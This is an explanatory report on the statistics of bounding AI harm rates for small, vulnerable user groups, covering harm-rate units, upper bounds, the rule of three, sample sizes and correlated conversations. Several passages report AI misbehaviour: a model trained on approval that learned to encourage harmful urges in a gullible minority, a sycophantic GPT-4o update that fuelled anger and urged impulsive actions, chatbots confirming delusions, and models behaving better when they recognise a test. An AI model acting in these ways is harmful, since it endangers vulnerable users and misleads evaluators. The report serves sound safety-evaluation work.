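# Statistical power for safety claims about rare groups of users

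## What a safety claim about a small group of users asserts

A safety claim about a group of users is a statement about how often an AI system does harm when people in that group use it. The group might be minors, people in a manic episode, or speakers of a language with little text online. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly publish safety figures for all users or all test prompts combined. Whether such a figure also holds for one small group is a statistical question, and most of the tools for answering it come from medicine and survey statistics, where the same problem arose decades earlier.

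A *group* is any set of users who share a trait, condition or circumstance, such as being fourteen years old or being in a mental health crisis this week, so people can enter and leave a group while they use the same product.

### The harm rate and its unit

The *harm rate* is the share of trials in which the model's behaviour counts as harmful under a fixed scoring rule. The scoring rule is whatever decides which responses count, such as a clinician with written criteria or a second language model acting as judge. A stricter rule gives the same model a higher rate. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate always depends also on how the testers elicited the responses, what threat they had in mind and how they sampled.

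A trial can be a message, a conversation or a user followed for a week, and the harm rate depends on which is chosen. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's messages is harmful, and every conversation contains 20 of the model's messages. If the harmful messages fall one to a conversation, 2% of conversations contain one. If they fall 20 to a conversation, only 0.1% do. For users who each have five such conversations a week, the share who meet at least one harmful message can be anything from 0.1% to 10%. A reader who knows only that one message in 1,000 is harmful cannot tell which of these rates applies.

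Published rates depend on what is counted and on the length of the trial. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older model, which reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 test prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the reported figure is per prompt. Users receive responses, and the rate per response cannot be worked out from the card. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of scenarios that ran over several turns. The two test sets differ in content, so the drop is not purely an effect of length, but quoting either number as "the" rate for people in crisis would be misleading.

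The unit also determines how much evidence there is. Altman and Bland (1997), in *Statistics Notes*, describe a drug trial whose analysts had 3,944 observations and a very small p-value, all from 58 patients. Measuring blood pressure in both of a patient's arms doubles the observations but adds almost no information. Similarly, twenty messages from one distressed user are not twenty independent observations. Nor are a hundred attempts by one expert tester independent if the tester adapts each attempt to the last, and Kaur counts them as a single trial.

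A failure rate also depends on which conversations are in the denominator. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, and found three in which a user who brought up self-harm got no crisis resources. (Four of the six authors worked for Ash's developer, Slingshot AI.) Three failures are 0.015% of the conversations sampled, 0.38% of the 800 that a language model had flagged as possibly risky, and 3.75% of the 80 that clinicians confirmed as risky after the product's own safety classifier had missed them. The highest figure is 250 times the lowest. A user at risk would want to know the share of failures among all conversations with someone at risk. None of the three figures measures exactly that, because the 800 include at least 264 that clinicians judged to involve no risk, and the 80 leave out every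 case that the classifier caught.

Using a fixed sentence form helps make these choices explicit. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone who counts AI harms should state who is at risk, what exposes them, which countable event is the harm, and over what period. Its worked example concerns conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the question is in how many of them per year the system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. This form separates the number of people exposed from the harm per exposure. A bare count of incidents combines the two and also depends on how readily people report incidents.

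### The running example

The examples from here on use one hypothetical service. It randomly samples 100,000 conversations from its *production traffic*, meaning real conversations with the deployed model rather than test prompts. The group of interest accounts for 0.1% of conversations, a fraction called the *group share*. A random sample would therefore contain roughly 100 conversations from the group, and the example assumes exactly 100 to simplify the arithmetic. The service tolerates a harm rate of 1% within the group. Outside the group, 0.1% of conversations are harmful.

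The share in the example is realistic for people in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. These are shares of users, however, while the example counts conversations.

If the harm rate within the group sits exactly at the tolerated 1%, how often does a random conversation both come from the group and go wrong? The group share and the harm rate multiply:

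0.1% × 1% = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one conversation in 100,000.

So the whole sample should contain about one harmful conversation from the group and about 100 from everybody else. It could easily contain none from the group. If each of the group's 100 conversations has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Multiplying the group's share by its rate of harm only gives a meaningful result if both use the same unit, so a share of users can't be multiplied by a rate per message.

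A case that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations is rare for someone drawing a sample, but a service with ten million conversations a day would still have about a hundred such cases daily.

### Estimates, upper bounds and two ways of being wrong

The harm rate in a sample is an *estimate* of the rate in the population that the sample represents. If two of the group's 100 sampled conversations are harmful, the estimate is 2%, but a second sample from the same week could easily have contained none, or four.

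A safety claim must make clear which larger population its estimate is about. The US standards agency NIST addressed this in February 2026 for tests made of fixed questions. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a model's performance on the test questions from its performance on the wider set of similar questions, and asks evaluators to say which they are estimating. Estimates for the wider set are more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of it. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test but not clearly on the wider set.

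The *upper bound* is the highest harm rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, here 95%. If all 100 of the group's conversations are harmless, the estimated harm rate is zero and the upper bound is about 3%, because a group with a true harm rate of 3% would still produce 100 harmless conversations about one time in twenty. The service tolerates a harm rate of 1%, so even if all 100,000 conversations were harmless, that would not show that the service meets its own standard for this group.

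An upper bound on a failure rate, like the rate itself, applies only to the kind of conversations it was calculated from. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations, found no failures, and gave an upper bound of 0.5%. That bound is correct for conversations in general, but only six of the 600 involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Finding no failures in six conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in conversations of that kind.

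A study of the group can produce a *false alarm*, finding that the group's harm rate exceeds the tolerated level when it does not, or a *miss*, failing to find an excess that exists. With a fixed amount of data, making one error rarer makes the other more common. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) point out in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* that which error is more important to avoid depends on how the result will be used. An auditor about to declare a formal violation that carries penalties should guard against false alarms, while someone screening for early signs of trouble should guard against misses and accept some unnecessary warnings. Tang and colleagues construct different tests for these two uses and argue that no single calibration serves both well.

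They also insist on setting the tolerance in advance, because a detectable difference can still be acceptable. In a large enough sample, a harm rate of 0.3% in the group would be clearly distinguishable from the 0.1% rate outside it, but still well under the tolerated 1%.

*Power* is the probability that a study reaches the conclusion it was built to reach when that conclusion is true. Take a study that declares a group's harm rate to be below 1% only if 299 of the group's conversations are all harmless. A group whose true rate is 1% would pass this test just under 5% of the time. If the group's true rate is 0.1%, the same as everyone else's, the study succeeds 74% of the time. If the true rate is 0.5%, which is also acceptable, it succeeds only 22% of the time. Low power hurts the developer here, because the study usually fails to show that an acceptable model is safe enough. In a study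 built to detect harm, low power hurts users, because the study often misses harm that exists. A statement that a study "had 80% power" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two conclusions the study was designed to reach.

The word "certify" is ambiguous in the same way. Tang and colleagues certify violations, while Kaur certifies low harm rates. Kaur uses "false certification" for a clean result from a harmful model, which this report calls a miss.

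### Four claims that sound alike

"The model is safe for this group" can mean at least four things, and the same data may support one without settling the others.

The simplest safety claim is that the harm rate in the group is below a ceiling fixed beforehand, which is 1% in the running example. Only data from the group are relevant to it. Kaur gives 299 trials without harm as the minimum for a 1% ceiling, about three times as many as the service's sample contains.

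A gap claim asserts that the group fares no worse than other users. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) treats ceilings and gaps with one formula, in which a group's disparity is its own rate minus a target. The target is a fixed number for a ceiling and the average over all users for a gap. A model can satisfy one claim and fail the other. A harm rate of 0.9% in the group meets the 1% ceiling but is nine times the rate outside the group. If the model caused harm in 3% of every group's conversations, there would be no gap, but every group would exceed the ceiling. A gap claim also usually takes more data to support. To show that the group's rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the 0.1% rate outside it, the upper bound on the group's rate has to fall below 0.2%. That takes about 1,500 conversations from the group, all harmless, even if the outside rate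 is known exactly.

Developers who release a new model often also want to claim that it is no worse for this group than the old one. This claim compares two unknown rates, and the uncertainty of the difference combines the sampling error of both. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 4,670 trials for each model, whereas 299 suffice for a 1% ceiling. Showing "no worse" differs slightly from detecting an improvement, because somebody must first decide how large a worsening would be acceptable, but it involves the same two sampling errors. The comparison also doesn't show how high the new model's harm rate is, and a model that is no worse than a bad one can still fail the group badly.

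The most ambitious claim is that no group fares badly. Supporting it requires a search over many groups, and its meaning depends on which groups were included. Cherian and Candès note that equal performance across a few broad groups does not rule out large disparities in smaller ones. But as more groups are tested, more will look bad by chance. An auditor who tests 50 groups, all of them within tolerance, with a 5% risk of false alarm in each test should expect two or three false alarms. Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, over 58 groups defined by combinations of race, gender and age. They looked for groups whose rate of false "high-risk" labels was at least five percentage points above average, and set the procedure so that at most about 10% of its flags would be false on average. To certify that groups do well, they require all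 the bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, because they consider a false certificate of fairness more damaging than a false flag.

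## How an average hides a failing group

An overall harm rate is a weighted average. Each group of users contributes its own harm rate multiplied by its share of the conversations. If the groups do not overlap and together include everyone,

overall rate = (share of group 1 × rate in group 1) + (share of group 2 × rate in group 2) + …

The running example needs only two terms, one for the 0.1% of conversations that come from the group and one for the other 99.9%. Suppose the harm rate starts at 0.1% in both, so the overall rate is 0.1% too. An update to the model then raises the group's rate to 10%, ten times what the service tolerates, and changes nothing for anyone else:

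(99.9% × 0.1%) + (0.1% × 10%) = 0.0999% + 0.01% = 0.1099%.

The group's rate has risen a hundredfold, but the average has risen only from 0.10% to 0.11%. The average changes by the group's share of users times the change in the group's rate, so if the group is one in a thousand users, the average changes by a thousandth as much as the group's rate.

In the service's sample of 100,000 conversations, the update raises the number of harmful conversations from about 100 to about 110. A count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, and it reaches 110 or more in roughly one sample in six when nothing has changed, so an analyst who watches only the total has little reason to look further. If the update had also lowered the rate for all other users from 0.1% to 0.09%, the overall rate would have fallen slightly, and the developer could truthfully have reported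 that the new model was safer on average.

### The ceiling that an average places on a group

An average does tell us something about each group. The harm within one group cannot exceed the harm in total, so the group's share times its rate is at most the overall rate. Dividing by the share gives a ceiling:

rate in the group ≤ overall rate ÷ group share.

For large groups this is informative, and for small ones it soon becomes useless. With an overall rate of 0.1%, the ceilings are:

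| Group share | Highest possible harm rate in the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

In the running example, an overall harm rate of 0.1% is compatible with harm in every one of the group's conversations. The overall rate alone can guarantee a rate below 1% in the group only if it is below 0.001%, or one harmful conversation in 100,000.

The 100% case is extreme, because it requires that nobody outside the group is harmed. An analyst who knew the outside rate could in principle subtract its contribution and recover the group's rate from what remains, but the last step is a division by 0.001, which multiplies every error by a thousand. Chance alone moves the overall rate in a sample of 100,000 by about 0.01 percentage points. After the division that becomes 10 percentage points, enough to confuse a group rate of 0.1% with one of 10%.

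The same arithmetic applies to published figures. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe form was reality distortion, such as Claude confirming a delusion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Roughly one conversation in 300 (0.33%) involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. Based on the overall rate alone, severe reality distortion could therefore appear in as many as 23% of the conversations with severely vulnerable users (0.076% divided by 0.33%).

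Nothing suggests that the true figure is that high, but the study's breakdowns show that the average is a poor guide to particular users. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The rate for relationships and lifestyle was roughly 8% in the paper and about 9.5% in the chart Anthropic published with its summary. The rate also rose steadily with the user's vulnerability, though part of that pattern may come from the labelling, since Claude Opus 4.5 rated both vulnerability and disempowerment potential from the same transcript. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The study mostly measured the potential for harm. Signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which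 is probably an undercount because people seldom return to a chat to report what happened next.

### How few members a sample contains

The running example optimistically assumes 100,000 scored conversations. If the service has people read a random 1,000 instead, it should expect one conversation from the group, and 37% of the time it will get none. Even if the group's harm rate is 10%, the chance that those 1,000 include a harmful conversation from the group is only about 10%. The full sample would contain about ten, alongside 100 harmful conversations from other users, and a reviewer would have to know who belongs to the group to see a pattern in the ten. With so few conversations from the group, the upper bound on its harm rate stays high even if all of them are harmless.

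With test prompts, the people who write the test choose each group's weight in the average. A test in English gives Zulu speakers a weight of zero, so their harm rate can't affect the result, however high it is.

Results from *HealMed* (2026), a collection of medical questions in nine languages that 23 physicians and other medical experts helped to build and check, show how weighting affects an average. Ten models answered its open-ended questions, and a language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers scoring below 3 was 10.3% in English, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. The average over all nine languages, weighted equally, is about 25%, far from the figure for either English or Zulu. If a service had 99.9% English speakers and 0.1% Zulu speakers, its overall share of low-scoring answers would be 10.3% to one decimal place, the same as for English speakers alone.

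A low score in *HealMed* is not the same as harm. Many of the weak answers in Zulu had trouble with terminology or fluency, and 22.5% received a low score for safety specifically. *HealMed* compared the scoring model with medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Agreement ranged from close in Thai to poor in Japanese, so the exact figures for Swahili and Zulu are uncertain.

The 59.7% is an average over ten models that differ widely. In the languages with little online text, GPT-5.4 scored about the same as in the others, while all eight open or medically specialised models scored lower. Models with the same average can also differ for particular users. On the multiple-choice and text-comparison questions, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B were each right about 65% of the time overall, but Qwen's accuracy was 26.8 percentage points lower in the languages with little online text than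 in the others, and Gemma's was 9.7 points lower.

Gaps between languages are not always this large. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Safety in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. A developer therefore cannot assume that a small language group is badly served and has to measure that group separately to find out.

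### Graders who do not know the user

Collecting more conversations from the group doesn't help if the grader, human or machine, can't tell who the user is. For example, someone might ask a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event and be told to eat at a moderate calorie deficit and exercise regularly. This is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. A grader who sees only the question and the answer has to give both cases the same score.

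The example comes from Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe for Whom?*, who measured how much the missing information matters. They wrote questions about health and personal finance, modelled on Reddit posts, that anybody might ask. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, describing each by 14 characteristics such as income, debt and health. An *LLM judge*, meaning a language model that scores responses, rated every answer on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It did so once for a generic user and once with a client's profile in view. The models' average scores fell in these ranges:

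| What the judge saw | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

The answers were identical within each comparison. For highly vulnerable clients, adding the profile lowered the rating from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". For clients with low vulnerability, grading without a profile was slightly too strict.

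Users often mention something about themselves, which could help the model give better advice. Kempermann and colleagues tested this in a second study by adding one, three or five facts about the client to the question. They chose the facts either by what professionals considered most relevant to safety or by what regular chatbot users said they would most likely disclose. The two methods produced nearly the same lists, and safety did not differ significantly between them. With the added facts, the safety rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a judge who had not seen the client's profile still scored the same answers about a point higher.

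The study's main weakness is that nobody checked the judge against human experts. A language model that reads a long list of a client's problems may mark an answer down because the list sounds alarming, even if the advice would do no harm. The researchers also chose the profiles themselves, three for each level of vulnerability and theme, so the results do not estimate a harm rate in any real population. The direction of the drop deserves more trust than its two-point size, because it was the same for all three models and in both subject areas, and because it is hard to see how a grader without the profile could have told the runner from the patient.

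Blind grading is a worse problem for a developer than a small sample. It gives a wrong estimate of the group's harm rate, and more data makes the developer more confident in that estimate without correcting it, whereas more data would reduce the uncertainty from a small sample.

### Approval that rises with the harm

Developers also judge a model by user approval, often measured with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Most failures lower average approval, but *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can raise it because the users it harms may be among the most satisfied.

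Before the problem became public, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced it in an experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-ups from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded good advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

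The researchers then ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Training on easily swayed users alone often left the scores unchanged, and when such users made up 2% of the total, any difference from the original model disappeared. This may be because almost none of the test prompts resemble messages from easily swayed users, which would give the group almost no weight in the average score, whatever its share of real users. Adding standard safety data to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The researchers simulated the users and designed some of them to reward harm, so the experiment shows that training on approval can produce a failure aimed at a small group, but not how often that happens in commercial training.

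In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It also says that before the release, the offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, "generally looked good". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared aggregate measures such as thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company chose to rely on the users' approval.

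That approval was not independent evidence, because the update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal in training. OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. If a developer trains a model to earn approval and then uses approval to judge the model, any harm that users enjoy will pass both stages. OpenAI's account gives no harm rates for particular groups, so we can't tell from it whether vulnerable users were worse affected than others. But the update had good aggregate results, on offline tests and with real users, and OpenAI later said that releasing it was the wrong call.

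Sharma and colleagues have since found the same tendency in ordinary use. They examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were more likely to get a thumbs-up than the average conversation. The thumbs-up rate fell below average when users had apparently acted on the model's advice or value judgements, often with regret, but stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. People choose whether to leave a rating, and the rating covers a whole conversation, so these figures may not hold for all users.

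However, training on human preferences does not necessarily make the problem worse. In a further experiment with 360 artificial prompts, Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score responses during training, to select among candidate answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the share of disempowering answers much. That is better than increasing the share, but a developer would want selection to reduce it.

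### When total harm is the right measure

One argument for still using the average is that it measures harm per conversation, regardless of who suffers it. If every harm counts equally, a failure in a tiny group adds little to the total. At ten million conversations a day, the update in the running example raises harmful conversations from 10,000 to 10,990. Lowering the rate for everybody else by a tenth would prevent 999 a day, slightly more than the 990 prevented by completely fixing the group's failure.

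For some decisions this is the right way to reason. A developer who can fund only one of two safeguards, and expects the harms they prevent to be equally serious, should usually choose the one that prevents more. A crisis line estimating how many extra calls to expect also needs a total. But the total depends on the size of the service as well as the rate, so it can be large even when the average is low. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at their rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

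The assumption that harms are equally serious is often false for these groups. Encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts is far worse than giving a healthy user a mediocre diet plan. Suppose a harmful conversation in the group does as much damage, on average, as 50 harmful conversations elsewhere. After the update, the group's 1,000 harmful conversations a day would count as 50,000, against 9,990 for everyone else. The group would then account for about five-sixths of the total harm but only 0.1% of conversations. Someone who cares only about total harm would still need to know the group's harm rate, because the unweighted average ignores how severe each harm is.

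The risk to each member is the right measure when the decision concerns the members. Group size doesn't affect that risk, so knowing that such users are rare doesn't help a parent decide whether a child should use a chatbot, or help a clinician advise a patient with bipolar disorder. If a member has five conversations a week, each with an independent 10% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful conversation that week is 41%. At the 0.1% rate outside the group, it is 0.5%.

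A developer that looked only at unweighted totals would have to accept that any failure, however severe for the people affected, is tolerable if the group is small enough, which few developers would say openly.

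## How many observations bound the harm rate in one group

A developer who wants to bound a small group's harm rate needs conversations from that group, because an overall average gives little information about it. The bound is easiest to calculate when none of those conversations is harmful.

### When no harm turns up

Suppose the group's true harm rate is p and its conversations are independent of one another. One conversation is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n conversations are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample has a probability of exactly 5%:

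(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the 100 group conversations in the running example, this gives 2.95%. Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in the 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for samples of more than 30. With no events in 30 observations, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. With no events in ten, the bounds are 30% and 26%, so the rule errs on the cautious side.

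The 95% describes how often the bound would hold over many repeated studies. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same bound for false alarms from a detector of AI-written text, warns that the bound does not mean the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below it, or predict that the next sample will be clean too. A group with a bound of 2.95% may have a true harm rate of 2%, in which case about 20 of the next 1,000 conversations would be harmful.

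A clean sample also can't show that harm ever happens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which none of the responses sampled from a model were harmful, so the lower bound on the harm rate stayed at zero. The data were equally consistent with a model that never does harm and one that rarely does.

### When some harm turns up

Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. If k of the n conversations are harmful, the upper bound is the harm rate at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For one harmful conversation, the equation is

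(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

The first term is the chance of no harmful conversations, and the second is the chance of exactly one. No simple formula solves the equation, but the answer is the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any statistics package can compute.

| Harmful conversations | Estimate if n = 100 | Upper bound if n = 100 | Upper bound for large n |
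|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.95% | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 1% | 4.66% | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 2% | 6.16% | 6.3/n |
| 3 | 3% | 7.57% | 7.8/n |

The beta formula in Basu (2026), *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, gives a bound that is correct at least 95% of the time. Basu describes it as correct exactly 95% of the time, but the percentage can be higher because the number of harmful conversations has to be a whole number. With 100 conversations, the bound is never below 2.95%, so it is always correct if the true rate is 2%. If the true rate is 4%, the bound is too low only when the sample contains no harmful conversations, which happens 1.7% of the time.

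### From the group's conversations to random ones

Solving the first formula for the number of conversations gives how many harmless ones are needed to bring the bound below a chosen ceiling. Dividing that number by the group share gives the size of the random sample that would, on average, contain that many conversations from the group.

| Ceiling | Group conversations, all harmless | Random sample, group share 1% | Random sample, group share 0.1% | Random sample, group share 0.01% |
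|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 | 2,990,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 | 2,995,000 | 29,950,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,995,600 | 29,956,000 | 299,560,000 |

In the running example, a random sample of 299,000 conversations will contain fewer than 299 from the group about half the time. The service would need to sample about 328,000 to have a 95% chance of getting at least 299.

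A large service can easily collect enough conversations. One with ten million a day produces 299,000 in about 43 minutes. But a person who spends two minutes on each would need about 10,000 hours to read them all. If the service could reliably identify the group's members, it would only have to score 299 conversations, which would take about ten hours. The reviewing time therefore depends mostly on how well the service can identify the group.

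### The chance that an acceptable model passes

A test that requires 299 conversations with no harm fails nearly every model whose harm rate in the group is at the 1% ceiling, but by chance it also fails about one in four models whose rate is only 0.1%.

The service can reduce this by allowing a few harmful conversations in a larger sample. Each row below describes a test that a model with a true harm rate of 1% passes at most 5% of the time.

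| Harmful conversations allowed | Group conversations needed | Pass rate if true harm rate is 0.1% | If 0.2% | If 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 93% | 46% |

For a developer who expects a rate near 0.1%, the second row is usually the better choice. It takes 58% more data and cuts the risk of failing an acceptable model from 26% to 8%. The results are worse for a model at half the tolerated rate (last column), which is also acceptable. To pass such a model 80% of the time, the service would need about 1,940 group conversations, with up to 12 harmful ones allowed. At a group share of 0.1%, that means 1.9 million random conversations. The amount of data needed grows as the true rate approaches the ceiling, so a developer whose model is just below the ceiling may find it easier to improve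 the model than to prove that it passes.

The service has to choose its row before it sees any results. Suppose it collects 299 conversations, finds one harmful, and then extends the sample to 473 under the one-failure rule. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it could pass at either sample size.

### What a clean result proves

An upper bound shows which harm rates the data leave open, but a decision-maker may want to know how much a clean result should change their mind. Kaur measures this with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model is bad divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For a clean result in n trials,

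likelihood ratio = [(1 − bad rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]^n.

A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. In the running example, the bad rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.1%. A hundred conversations would all be harmless 37% of the time at the bad rate and 90% at the acceptable rate, a ratio of 0.40. An auditor who initially thought the two rates equally likely should give the bad rate a probability of 29% after 100 harmless conversations and 6% after 299.

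The same hundred conversations can rule out a severe failure in the group, even though they can't show that its harm rate is below 1%. If an update had raised the rate to 10%, a sample of 100 with no harmful conversations would occur about once in 38,000 tries.

A clean result quickly becomes weaker evidence as harms get rarer. Kaur compares a harm rate with half that rate, because developers often claim to have halved a problem. With 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 when the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, so it only slightly favors the lower rate. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would also produce no harm on 520 prompts 59% of the time. Keeping this risk of false certification below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Seven of the eight are large enough for a rate of 1%.

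Whether a clean result or a single harmful response is stronger evidence depends on the harm rate. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much information as one harmful response, because we would expect about five harmful responses at that rate. At a harm rate of 0.01%, one harmful response carries about 26 times as much information as a clean result. The two are equal at a harm rate of about 0.13%. Kaur's calculation therefore supports the common criticism that clean safety test results are worthless, but only for rare harms.

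Kaur then asks how rare a harm must be before no affordable test can certify its absence. If N is the largest number of independent trials anyone can run, r is the acceptable rate divided by the bad rate, and τ is the likelihood ratio that the decision requires, the boundary is approximately

lowest certifiable rate ≈ −ln(τ) ÷ [N × (1 − r)].

With 100,000 trials and both r and τ set to 0.5, the boundary is about one in 72,000. Below that rate, even a result with no observed harm falls short of the required evidence. For a claim about one group, N counts only trials from that group. In the running example, only 100 of the 100,000 trials come from the group, so the boundary is about 1.4%, which is above the ceiling the service wants to test.

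Kaur presents this boundary as a calculation, but its inputs involve judgement. A τ of 0.5 only requires the result to halve the odds that the model is bad. Kaur derives stricter values from the stakes. Someone who starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a τ of 0.01. With 100,000 trials, the boundary then rises to about one in 11,000. To meet this standard, a clean test needs 915 trials at a bad rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

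The result also rests on assumptions that a real test may not meet:

- The scoring rule stays fixed. A stricter rule can move a harm from below the boundary to above it.
- The test resembles real use. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so this does not show how well the tests represent deliberate attacks.
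- The model behaves the same way in the test as in use. If it recognises the test and behaves better, a clean result is worth less than the formula gives.
- The trials are independent and come from plain sampling.

Methods that drop the last assumption can do somewhat better. *Importance sampling* draws responses in a way that makes harmful ones more common, then weights each response to correct for this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 1,000 such responses per query mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones. For a fixed query, that could lower Kaur's boundary about tenfold. But importance sampling doesn't add queries from the group, so it helps much less when the uncertainty comes from variation among the group's members.

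Kaur's formula also covers expert red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harm. Suppose a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, and a passive test would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to match it at a bad rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67. Measuring these success rates requires reference models, including at least one known to have the problem, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report them. Even a campaign that reliably separates bad models from acceptable ones shows only whether the model has a weakness. A developer would still need data from real use to estimate how often the group encounters it.

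### Correlated conversations

All the sample sizes so far depend on the trials being independent. Conversations with the same user often share a topic, a mood and a way of writing, so if one goes wrong, the others are more likely to go wrong too. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures this dependence as the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between users rather than within them. It is 0 if a user's conversations are independent and 1 if they all turn out the same way.

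The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave the standard correction in 1965. With m conversations per user,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

and dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to sets of texts by the same writer and notes that the average number per writer is a reasonable stand-in for m when the numbers differ. Confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 doubles their width.

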